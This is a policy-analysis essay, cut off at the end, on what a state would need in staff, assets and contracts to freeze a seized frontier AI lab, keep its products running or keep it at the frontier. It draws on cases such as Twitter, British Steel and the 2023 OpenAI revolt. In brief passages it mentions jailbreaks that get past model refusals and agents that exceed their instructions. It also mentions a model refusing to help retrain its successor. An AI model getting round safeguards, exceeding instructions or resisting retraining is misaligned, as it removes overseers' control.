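A custodian cannot lock up what the lab's researchers remember. Unlike weights, the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems are scattered across code, documents, messages and people, and a researcher can pass some of this knowledge on in a short conversation or a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways an organisation could lose it and concludes that computer security alone would not be enough to protect it.

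The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. It has to be in place before people learn the secrets. The strongest versions restrict travel, remote work and communication, and some of the measures might take years of preparation and government support. Their proposal is therefore more useful to a government planning ahead than to one that has just taken over a lab. Compartments would also complicate a takeover, since the custodian would have to question more people to understand the whole lab.

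After a takeover, the state could seize documents, enforce confidentiality agreements, restrict where former employees may work, and track what they do next. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking key researchers high on technical readiness, but note that it would fail if the researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate. Tracking people who have committed no crime would also meet legal resistance in a democracy, and might prompt some of them to leave the country sooner.

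A freeze makes it harder to keep researchers because it takes away their work. The engineers who guard the stored weights still have a job, but the people who know how to build the next model have little to do, and a rival lab can offer them a salary and the chips to continue. The lab's methods can then spread through the industry even while the state keeps the old weights under guard.

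## What it takes to keep existing products running

Keeping a model locked up takes guards and a good inventory, but keeping it on sale takes staff who can keep it answering requests day and night. Customers notice within minutes when it stops, so the government needs these staff from the first hour of a takeover. Most of them do work similar to that of engineers at any large internet company. The rest know how one particular model behaves, and the state would struggle to replace them in time.

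### The work behind a served model

When a customer sends a question to a model such as Claude, one program checks the account and another looks for forbidden requests. A third passes the text to a group of chips that holds a copy of the model's weights. The chips produce the answer piece by piece while working on other customers' requests, and a meter counts the text in both the question and the answer to calculate the bill.

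Engineers have to keep enough of these groups running to meet demand, which rises and falls over the day. When chips fail, the engineers move traffic to other data centres, slow some users down or turn them away. Cloud companies do this every day for other products, and those that resell Claude also have some experience with it.

Faulty software updates are a less obvious risk, because they can make a service's answers worse without taking it offline. In a September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. The company's usual tests missed this bug, and finding it took engineers who understood the hardware and could also tell when the model's answers were worse than they should be.

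Abuse monitoring divides in a similar way. Contractors can deal with stolen credit cards and spam, but recognising a customer who is using a series of harmless-looking questions to learn how to build a weapon takes someone who knows what the model can do and how people have misled it before. If that customer has found wording that gets past the model's refusals, an engineer can add a filter within hours, but a lasting fix usually requires fine-tuning the model.

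| Task | What ordinary specialists can do | What takes people who know the model | When neglect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and outages | Replace machines, move traffic | Fit the model onto different chips | Minutes |
| Software updates | Patch operating systems and networks | Notice that answers have become worse | Hours to weeks |
| Abuse monitoring | Block fraud and spam | Recognise dangerous use and new tricks | Days, or only after harm |
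| Repair of new flaws | Switch off a feature | Write filters, retrain and test the model | Hours to weeks |
| Billing | Nearly all of it | Explain unusual usage | Weeks |
| Cloud and chip contracts | Pay bills, negotiate terms | Forecast how many chips the model needs | Months |
| Customer support | Answer routine questions | Explain changes in the model's behaviour | Days |

The times are rough estimates. At a lab of Anthropic's size, a few hundred people might have knowledge essential to the service, compared with a few dozen for a full freeze, though these numbers are also guesses.

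### How an unimproved service ages

If the state kept the chips running and changed nothing, Claude would answer questions about as well six months after the takeover as on the first day. Some customers would welcome that, because businesses test their software against a particular version of a model and an unexpected change can break their software. Ordinary users also become attached to old models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying users within days.

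But rivals keep improving, and switching is often easy. Schneier describes the leading models as "basically commodities" that perform and behave alike, with free competitors only a few months behind. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how quickly customers respond to a weaker product. Revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing for the company. The blogger attributes the slowdown to several Claude models that users disliked and an impressive rival from OpenAI, though others blame the season. Revenue still grew, so customers evidently do not all leave in the first bad quarter. But Anthropic was releasing new models throughout, and a state-run service without new ones would probably do worse.

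The takeover itself would drive some customers away. A foreign bank or ministry would have good reason to ask who could now read its requests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, surely overstated the problem when he predicted that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

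A frozen model also becomes less safe over time, because its refusals stay the same while attackers learn and share new ways around them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. A custodian should therefore expect people to find new weaknesses in a frozen model. Filters around the model can protect against some of them without changing the weights, as long as someone keeps writing new filters. The custodian can also limit access, for instance by serving only businesses whose identity it has verified.

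It is uncertain how long such a service would stay worth running, but several months seems realistic if the engineers and abuse teams stay. After a year, it would probably have lost its most demanding customers, because they have the most to gain from a better model.

### What switching off would cost

Anthropic's revenue gives a lower bound on how much its customers rely on it. The company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue averaged about $183 million a day. In the twelve months to September, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, including more than half of the Fortune 500, and about 250 spent $10 million or more.

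Existing customers are also becoming more dependent. Based on the retention figure in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending an average of about $900 by September 2026, including those who cut back or left. Much of the spending goes on programming and other work built into companies' daily routines, where a sudden stop would be far more disruptive than the loss of a chatbot. ChatGPT reaches more individuals, with 800 million people using it each week in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

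The loss from shutting down Anthropic's products wouldn't equal the revenue they bring in, because many customers would move to a rival. Small users could switch in an afternoon, but a company with software built around Claude would have to retest everything. Rivals might also lack the chips to serve all these customers at once. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, so even a few urgent moves could use up much of a competitor's spare capacity. Customers faced a smaller version of this problem in June 2026, when a government order took one Anthropic model out of service.

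Switching off the service would also leave computing bills to pay. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI company of Elon Musk's SpaceX, over terms that run into 2029. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, the payments to it alone will come to about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A state that ended the service would have to keep paying, sell the capacity to another lab or break the contracts. If it kept the service running, revenue from customers would cover much of the cost. Computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

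A financially healthy lab could pay to keep its products running for some time, since thezvi puts Anthropic's cash in hand at $131 billion. A government that stepped in because the lab had run out of money would have no such reserves to draw on.

### Twitter with a fifth of its staff

Twitter is the best-known test of how few people can keep an online service running. It had about 7,500 employees when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and he laid off roughly half of them within about a week. In April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. The site did not collapse, although many engineers had predicted it would.

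Twitter did become less reliable in early 2023. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted at least four widespread outages in February, compared with nine in all of 2022. On 6 March, a change to the system that other programs use to reach Twitter broke links and images across the site. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company had assigned only one reliability engineer to the project behind the change.

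Safety work suffered in ways that an outage chart would not show. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later obtained company figures showing that the number of trust and safety engineers had fallen from 279 to 55. Responses to user reports of hateful posts had slowed by 20 per cent.

Twitter's experience is encouraging for a lab because it shows that a mature service can survive losing most of its staff, many of whom were working on new features, sales or things that could wait. But Musk chose whom to dismiss, and Twitter still had to ask some of them to return. After a government takeover, employees would choose whether to leave, and those with the best offers elsewhere might include the few who understand the serving software. Twitter also faced no risk comparable to a customer extracting weapons advice. A lab that lost four-fifths of its safety engineers would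 be running a much more dangerous service, even if its site stayed up and its customers noticed nothing.

### British Steel under binding orders

The British government took over operations at British Steel without having planned to. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, wanted to close the last two blast furnaces in the United Kingdom, at Scunthorpe. On 12 April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single day that let the business secretary give the company binding instructions. Officials and consultants from Ernst & Young reached the site that evening, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the premises and the accounts, though Jingye still owned every share.

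The furnaces stayed lit, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) records that on 25 April the plant was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. Management also had to fill 203 critical roles, equivalent to about one in eighteen of the existing workforce. It largely succeeded in attracting people, including some former employees, and the permanent workforce rose from 3,683 to 4,052 by the end of January 2026.

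Spending was harder to control. Over the same period the government spent £377 million, about £1.3 million a day, with no budget set in advance and no clear way to end its involvement. Of the £359 million it gave the company, more than half went on raw materials, only about a sixth on staff, and £1.2 million on investment projects. Old equipment kept failing, and production fell short of the weekly plan almost every week. By May 2026 support for the company's running costs had reached £484 million (Outlook India, *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*). The state took full ownership on 16 July (ABC News, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*, 2026), with compensation for Jingye still undecided (NDTV, *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*, 2026).

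The financial pattern could easily recur at a failing AI lab, with spending on computing power instead of iron ore. Officials who plan to keep the lab running for a few weeks may end up paying for years, and cutting investment to save money makes the service worse. A takeover would also require government staff. The British department had about 32 full-time officials in its core steel team, supported by up to 19 lawyers and others.

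The ease of hiring is much less likely to carry over to an AI lab. Workers at Scunthorpe told the auditors that several generations of one family often worked at the plant, and few could have taken their skills to a nearby rival for more money. Customers were tied to the company too, since it supplied 80 per cent of the steel needed by Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway tracks. A lab's products would be easier to restart than a furnace, which is costly to bring back once it cools. Taking a model offline for a day would lose customers but wouldn't damage the model.

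### Nexperia and partners beyond the state's reach

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He feared that the chief executive was moving technology and money abroad. The order let the minister block harmful decisions, and a Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive. According to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*, the ministry denied that the measure was a takeover and claimed no legal control over the company. The minister expected little disruption, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) said normal production could continue "unhampered".

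That was true in Nijmegen, but about 80 per cent of Nexperia's capacity for assembling and testing chips was in mainland China (S&P Global, 2025), and China blocked exports from those plants. The Chinese units then stopped following instructions from headquarters. At the end of October, Nexperia halted shipments of silicon wafers to its plant in Dongguan, a move that Hajdari (2025), in *European carmakers warn of supply shocks as Nexperia halts chip exports*, described as a new threat to Europe's carmakers.

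These were cheap, standard parts, and S&P Global expected carmakers to find other suppliers fairly easily, but Honda didn't find them quickly enough. It stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, and about 110,000 vehicles in North America were affected, according to a memo to dealers, CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025) reports. World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* reports that the disruption cost Honda 150 billion yen, about $1 billion, and that the company attributed this to relying on a single supplier for some parts.

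The minister suspended the order on 19 November, after seven weeks, but the company remained split. Carmakers reportedly began buying wafers in Europe and shipping them to the Chinese unit themselves (Automotive Logistics, *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*). After employees in China lost access to their accounts in March 2026, the Chinese operations built their own information systems, according to a company filing reported by the state-run Global Times (*Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). A year after the order, Nexperia's headquarters acknowledged that it had no control over the Chinese operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026). In November 2026 a Dutch court was still imposing new restrictions on Wingtech (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

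A US takeover of a US lab would be easier in this respect, because American law reaches the lab's main cloud and chip suppliers. Foreign governments could still tell their own companies to stop using the service, or prevent a data centre on their territory from hosting it. A British order over Google DeepMind would be much closer to the Nexperia case, because the lab is based in London but its parent company and much of the computing power it relies on are American. In either country, officials should find out who controls each step of the service before they give an order. Honda's experience also suggests that they should not assume customers have arranged a substitute.

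### What bank regulators demand in advance

Governments have more practice at taking over failing banks, and since the 2008 financial crisis they have made banks help to prepare. A bank's critical functions are those whose sudden end would harm the wider economy, such as processing payments. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require large banks to identify these functions and the services and people behind them. In 2024, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule that required insured banks with at least $100 billion in assets to name key personnel and propose a way of keeping them.

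Keeping staff after a takeover can be simple. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary. About two weeks later, the FDIC agreed to sell most of the bank to a competitor, First Citizens.

A government could ask the same of AI labs without taking one over. Each lab would list the products that hospitals, utilities or public agencies depend on, name the people who can keep those products running, and train a deputy for each. Its cloud contracts would bar providers from cutting off service because of a change of control. This would lower N and raise S in the earlier measure at little cost, and officials would know whom to ask to stay on the first day of a takeover.

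The comparison with Silicon Valley Bank is weakest on pay and on finding a buyer. An extra 50% of salary for six weeks means little to an engineer with valuable stock options. Another bank could take over Silicon Valley Bank's accounts because a deposit is worth the same at any sound bank. But if a rival lab moved Anthropic's customers to its own model, they would get different answers. To give them the same service, the rival would need Anthropic's weights, which a state worried about theft might not want to hand over.

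### Rescue and public ownership

Keeping products running is most clearly the main goal when the government takes over a lab to rescue it financially. The plan by Schneier and his co-author for labs that fail in the markets assumes that the public would still value their products. It would divide each company in two. National laboratories would continue the research under congressional supervision, and the computing operations would become something like an electricity or water utility. The utility's purpose would be almost entirely to keep products running, and it could start at once, while Congress was still deciding how much research to fund.

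They would also cut the pay of the best-paid researchers to civil-service levels and let those who object leave. How many staff would go depends on why the lab failed. If the whole industry had collapsed, employees would hold worthless shares and have few other offers, and most of the people who run the service might stay. If only one lab had failed, its rivals would hire the best of them within weeks. A rescuer who mainly wanted to keep the products running would postpone the pay cut, at least for the engineers and abuse teams.

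Public ownership starts with a healthier company. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and promote better ones. A 5 per cent annual dividend would provide more than $1,000 for every American. Fortune (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law.

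Half of the stock might not give the commission control of every lab. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would leave it with only about a quarter of the votes on most matters, unless the law also changed that share. The bill's one serious threat to continuity is its deadline for separating AI from other businesses. Companies with both would have 90 days to do so, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Google's models run on its own chips in its own data centres, and separating them in three months without an outage would be very hard.

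The dividend depends on products that people pay for, so the public owner would want the service to continue and would soon want better models as well. Schneier's main objection in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* is that a government that profits from AI companies will favour their growth over the public interest, as he thinks Norway's oil investments have inhibited its climate policy. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the votes could serve that purpose. But each slowdown would reduce the fund that pays the dividend, and a commission under pressure to keep up payments would struggle to accept a service that never improved.

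A freeze with service involves much of the same daily work but has a different aim. The state has stepped in to stop training or secure the weights, and it keeps the products on to spare users a sudden loss. Unlike a rescuer or public owner, the custodian of a freeze cannot retrain a flawed model, but it also doesn't need to keep customers. As customers leave, it has fewer chips to run and fewer copies of the weights to guard. It could stop accepting new customers on the first day, give businesses a few months to move, and then keep only hospitals and other essential users.

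## What it takes to keep advancing the frontier

A state that wants a lab to keep building stronger models needs everyone who keeps the products running, plus the researchers and engineers who make the next model. It cannot give the researchers and engineers exact instructions, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that pressure from the state would slow them down and drive some of them out, until the government controlled a lab that was no longer at the frontier.

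### How coercion could slow a lab

jhallard leaves the law aside, assumes that a determined government will get its way, and asks what the lab would lose in the process.

AI labs need land, power and machinery, as steelworks do, but steelworks follow a known process, while labs have to experiment. Researchers test an idea on a series of small models, trust that the trend will hold at larger sizes, and then commit to an expensive run. The results may still fall short, and the researchers then have to work out why. A good research choice can benefit a lab for years. OpenAI invested early in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and in early 2026 jhallard still saw the benefit in the company's maths and science results.

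The researchers needed to keep advancing the frontier are scarce, and because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, they can leave one lab and join a rival immediately. jhallard suggests that an outstanding researcher may earn fifty times as much as a good one, which no government pay scale could match. But many of the best are already rich and care more about the mission, their standing and the problems they work on than about pay. For example, senior staff left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic.

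When staff leave a lab, they take their tacit knowledge with them. jhallard includes work habits in this knowledge, such as a shared understanding of how hard to work and how to get things done.

Three feedback loops then turn a small lead into a large one. Customers choose products built on the best model, and their questions, corrections and preferences become training data for the next model. Their payments raise the company's value, which helps it buy chips and hire. Because most of the daily work at a lab is writing software, a better coding model also helps staff build the next model sooner. jhallard considers this last loop the most important and cites reports that xAI's programmers used Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut off their access.

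jhallard invents a story to show how the loops could run backwards, starting from the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, and then the newest one. The new model refuses some military and surveillance requests, so the government forces the lab to fine-tune it to stop refusing them. Staff do the work, but they stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves and show less initiative. A few senior alignment researchers resign. Managers have to reorganise the research teams, and newcomers take over fragile systems they do not understand.

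Investors then lower the company's valuation, and it struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees those contracts in return for board seats and more classified work. That work requires security clearances and makes it harder for colleagues to talk to one another. As the shares fall, employees who came for the money leave too. Customers switch to faster rivals, and the lab loses their payments and their data.

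jhallard's time at a frontier lab gives the account of how staff behave some authority, but this is a thought experiment in which every step goes badly. Money would matter less after a full takeover, because the state could pay for chips itself, and Anthropic's $131 billion in cash is a cushion that the imaginary lab lacked. The loss of customer data would hurt only gradually. The coding loop would keep working for as long as staff could use the lab's own models.

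A government could break that loop by accident. In June 2026 a US export control order suspended access to two Anthropic models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. A takeover order with similar wording would deprive many foreign engineers of their best coding tools, even if they wanted to stay. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Anthropic's announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026) and expected the June order to make it much harder for the top labs to recruit foreigners, who are a significant share of their best staff. He also asserted, without arguing the point there, that the government could not nationalise the labs and run them effectively.

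### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

Most of jhallard's argument depends on whether staff would really leave. OpenAI came close to finding out in 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the end of Monday, 747 of its 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had promised to hire anyone who came. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had helped to dismiss Altman.

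A few senior people had already resigned. Greg Brockman, the company's president, left after losing his seat on the board. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, reported that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two leaders of the work on GPT-4, had also quit. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The board gave way within days, and Altman returned.

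The letter probably overstated how many employees would have left. According to a Business Insider report relayed by Wccftech, one OpenAI employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, and some staff felt pressured to sign. Microsoft's offer was only verbal. Signing also made financial sense for employees who owned shares. Investors were about to buy some of those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail unless Altman came back.

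A government could therefore avoid three of the grievances that led OpenAI's employees to revolt against the board by keeping the chief executive, honouring employees' shares and explaining its reasons on the first day. If it dismissed the managers and cancelled the shares, it should expect a similar letter from employees, and it would find it harder to back down than the board did.

The revolt also shows how quickly employees can organise. They planned to leave together for a company with plenty of chips, which would have kept the team intact, whereas separate resignations would have scattered it. The state could make a joint departure less attractive by ordering cloud companies not to host a breakaway lab, but it could hardly stop hundreds of people from taking jobs at several rivals.

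OpenAI's later history suggests that a lab can survive losing its stars. Sutskever and Murati both left in 2024 and founded their own companies, yet OpenAI stayed among the leading labs. Pachocki, who had come back, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist that year. But OpenAI's managers were free to choose the successors, and the two departures were months apart, whereas a takeover could bring similar departures in a single week.

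### Assembling a team and holding it together

A state that lost the researchers might try to hire new ones with high pay, as Meta did in 2025. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI research, lists six companies in the top tier of Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 these were, in order, Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta was not on the list, but it was early to judge a team assembled the previous summer, since a new group needs time to design and train a model. A delay of that length would be hard to accept for a government that took over a lab to stay at the frontier.

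xAI is a more encouraging example. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and less than three years later it stood second on the same list, eight points behind Anthropic. It is therefore possible to build a frontier team from almost nothing, given enough money, chips and freedom to hire. Chat ratings don't cover everything a frontier model can do, and a founder who recruits volunteers has an easier task than an official replacing people who resigned in protest. Even so, jhallard's picture of irreplaceable teams fits a takeover that must keep its place from month to month better than one that can wait two or three years.

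States have also kept top scientists at work. When the US Army set up the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 to design the atomic bomb, it wanted to make the scientists officers. Two leading physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian, run by the University of California. The Army also wanted to keep each group's knowledge separate, but the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where scientists could discuss the whole project. Many of them were motivated above all by the fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany would not, but almost nobody followed him. After the war the laboratory's staff fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000.

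A seized AI lab would also find it harder than Los Alamos did to keep its staff. A physicist who wanted to design an atomic bomb had nowhere else to do it, whereas an AI researcher can choose among several rival companies. A government could remove that choice by merging the labs into one national project, but it would also remove the competition that drives them. Forced work can produce excellent engineering, as when Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber while imprisoned in a design bureau run by the Soviet secret police. But a democracy could not hold a lab's staff that way, and a ministry can specify a bomber much more easily than a better AI model.

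Private contractors still operate most US national laboratories for the government. Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, defends this arrangement in his notes on a proposal for publicly owned AI. He expects AI specialists to keep leaving government until it offers competitive terms, a compelling mission and a culture that supports its best performers. Cowen is more pessimistic. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he says the atomic bomb was built under top-down control, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. That is good evidence about who can start a frontier lab, but weaker evidence about whether a state could keep an existing team together by leaving its managers, contracts and working habits alone.

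### Assets the state can hold and people it cannot

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, says in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that a company moving abroad to escape the government's reach would have to take its chips, money, intellectual property and employees with it.

The president could block the movement of the chips, money and intellectual property without asking Congress. Export rules cover advanced chips, and moving them abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks courts would read the act broadly enough to cover frontier AI, including the weights. Hiding the move would be nearly impossible, because a frontier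 company would need to move millions of chips and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand.

Redwood accepts that these measures probably would not stop individual employees from leaving with their own money. It expects them to be poor competitors, because what they remember would probably not make up for the chips, code and weights they left behind.

That reassurance applies only to researchers who go abroad. Someone who quits a state-run lab in San Francisco can join a nearby rival that already has its own chips, code and models. Even if the state prevents the lab from re-forming overseas, it could still lose its place at the frontier to another American company.

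The assets Redwood lists are most of what the state needs for a freeze. A government that wants stronger models could also pass those assets to a more cooperative lab. jhallard thinks a rival could put an existing data centre to use within weeks, if it had the staff. It would gain the rest more slowly, if at all, because code and training methods often depend on the design of the model they were made for, and the most valuable knowledge may not be in any file.

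Redwood also points out that it is easier to stop a lab from leaving than to nationalise it. A president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed such a seizure have expired. The government may therefore be able to keep the assets in the country well before it can direct the people who use them.

### Research by AI agents

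jhallard also supplies the best argument against the essay's own conclusion. Staff have power over the government because the lab cannot work without them, and every frontier lab is trying to automate as much of their work as it can. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. One in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would look more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience in managing. Officials can replace an executive or threaten one with personal liability, but those tools work poorly on hundreds of researchers. A patient government could therefore wait for automation to weaken the staff's position and take over afterwards. jhallard thinks this may be the likeliest outcome in the long run.

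Automation has advanced since jhallard wrote. In September 2026, Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, though that share doesn't show who decided what to write. In a post that month on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

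OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that agents were solving infrastructure problems that had once required specialists. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, according to Fortune (2026). If agents can replace such specialists, they would help a state keep training runs going after engineers left.

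Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work staff hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

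The most important evidence for planning a takeover concerns research judgement, which the state would lose if senior researchers left. Anthropic compared the next steps people chose in research sessions with those a model proposed. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Deciding which project deserves months of computing power is harder than choosing the next step within one, and Anthropic still considers people better at it. If the trend continues, that advantage may not last long.

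Suppose that most of the supervisors have resigned and the state still has the weights, the code and the agents. The agents could read years of records and answer a newcomer's questions at any hour. They could also repeat old experiments to recover lessons that nobody wrote down. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time on this test in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later. With the agents' help, researchers from a rival lab or a university might learn the supervisors' job in weeks instead of months.

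The government would still have to decide what the AI agents should do. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An outsider could be given those powers on the first day without knowing how to use them well, and the agents would carry out a bad plan just as quickly as a good one. With fewer experienced supervisors, the lab would also be slower to notice agents that made mistakes or exceeded their instructions. A model that refuses certain military requests might also refuse to help build a successor without those limits, and the staff best able to retrain it could be among those who had just left in protest.

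Automation can also make each remaining employee more important. Anthropic says that human code review has become its bottleneck, as The Decoder reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

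**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

If AI did 90 per cent of the work almost instantly, the lab would work about ten times as fast, and its speed would depend almost entirely on how quickly people did the remaining work. If half of those people then resigned, that work would take twice as long, and the lab would slow to about five times its original speed. It would still be far faster than before automation, but half as fast as an equally automated rival that had kept its staff. The comparison with rivals is what matters, because the frontier is whatever the best lab has reached.

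Staying near the frontier would be easier if the lab's rivals slowed down too. In the market collapse that Schneier imagines, several labs would lose their funding together, and a nationalised one could keep up with a smaller team. A government that took over one lab in a healthy industry would not have this advantage, because the lab's rivals would still be funded.

### A worked example

The table uses the earlier measure, gap = N − R − S, to compare the three goals at an invented lab with 770 employees, the size of OpenAI in November 2023. N is the number of people a task needs, R is the number who stay and S is the number of substitutes. The table adds H, the number of qualified people before the takeover, and R is H multiplied by the retention rate. Every value of H, N and S is an assumption. The comparison assumes a full freeze, and frontier development includes all the tasks.

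| Task | Goals that need it | H | N | S | Gap at 80% retention | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify copies of the weights | All three | 30 | 8 | 2 | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 |
| Hand over accounts and keys | All three | 15 | 3 | 0 | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Run inference and fix outages | Products, frontier | 60 | 25 | 10 | −33 | −21 | −9 | 3 |
| Watch for misuse and repair flaws | Products, frontier | 40 | 20 | 2 | −14 | −6 | 2 | 10 |
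| Carry out large training runs | Frontier | 40 | 24 | 4 | −12 | −4 | 4 | 12 |
| Post-train new models | Frontier | 50 | 35 | 3 | −8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Choose and design new models | Frontier | 50 | 42 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 32 |

A positive number means a task has too few people. Frontier development fails even if 80 per cent of staff stay, because the lab has two researchers too few to choose and design new models. At 60 per cent, it also lacks post-training staff. The lab can still maintain its products at that level, but not at 40 per cent, when too few people remain to watch for misuse and repair the model. Customers might not notice, because the site would stay up. Outages become unmanageable only at 20 per cent, when the lab still has just enough people for a freeze.

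The lowest retention the state can tolerate for any task is (N − S) / H, which is 20 per cent for both freeze tasks, 45 per cent for misuse and repairs, and 84 per cent for designing new models. The last figure depends heavily on the guess that the lab can spare only eight of its 50 leading researchers. If 25 of them were enough, the limit for design would drop to 50 per cent, and post-training would become the first task to fail, at 64 per cent. Under any assumptions, frontier development is at least as hard as keeping the products running, because it includes all the same work.

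In the table, AI agents would count as substitutes for researchers. To keep the design of new models going, they would have to replace two researchers at 80 per cent retention but 32 at 20 per cent. They could therefore help a lab through moderate losses long before they could make up for a mass walkout. Automation could also lower N, though a lab that cut its staff to match would have no more people to spare than before.

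Real departures would be uneven. If 13 of the 15 people who hold the accounts and keys resigned and everyone else stayed, the company would keep 98 per cent of its staff and the freeze would still fail. The table also treats researchers within a team as interchangeable, which makes frontier development look easier than it is.

The goals also require staff for different lengths of time. If a fifth of the remaining staff leave every month, 80 per cent are still there after one month, when a custodian has probably finished the handover for a freeze. After six months about 26 per cent remain, which in this example is just enough to prevent outages and far too few to build the next model.

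## How long a freeze stays useful and what a restart requires

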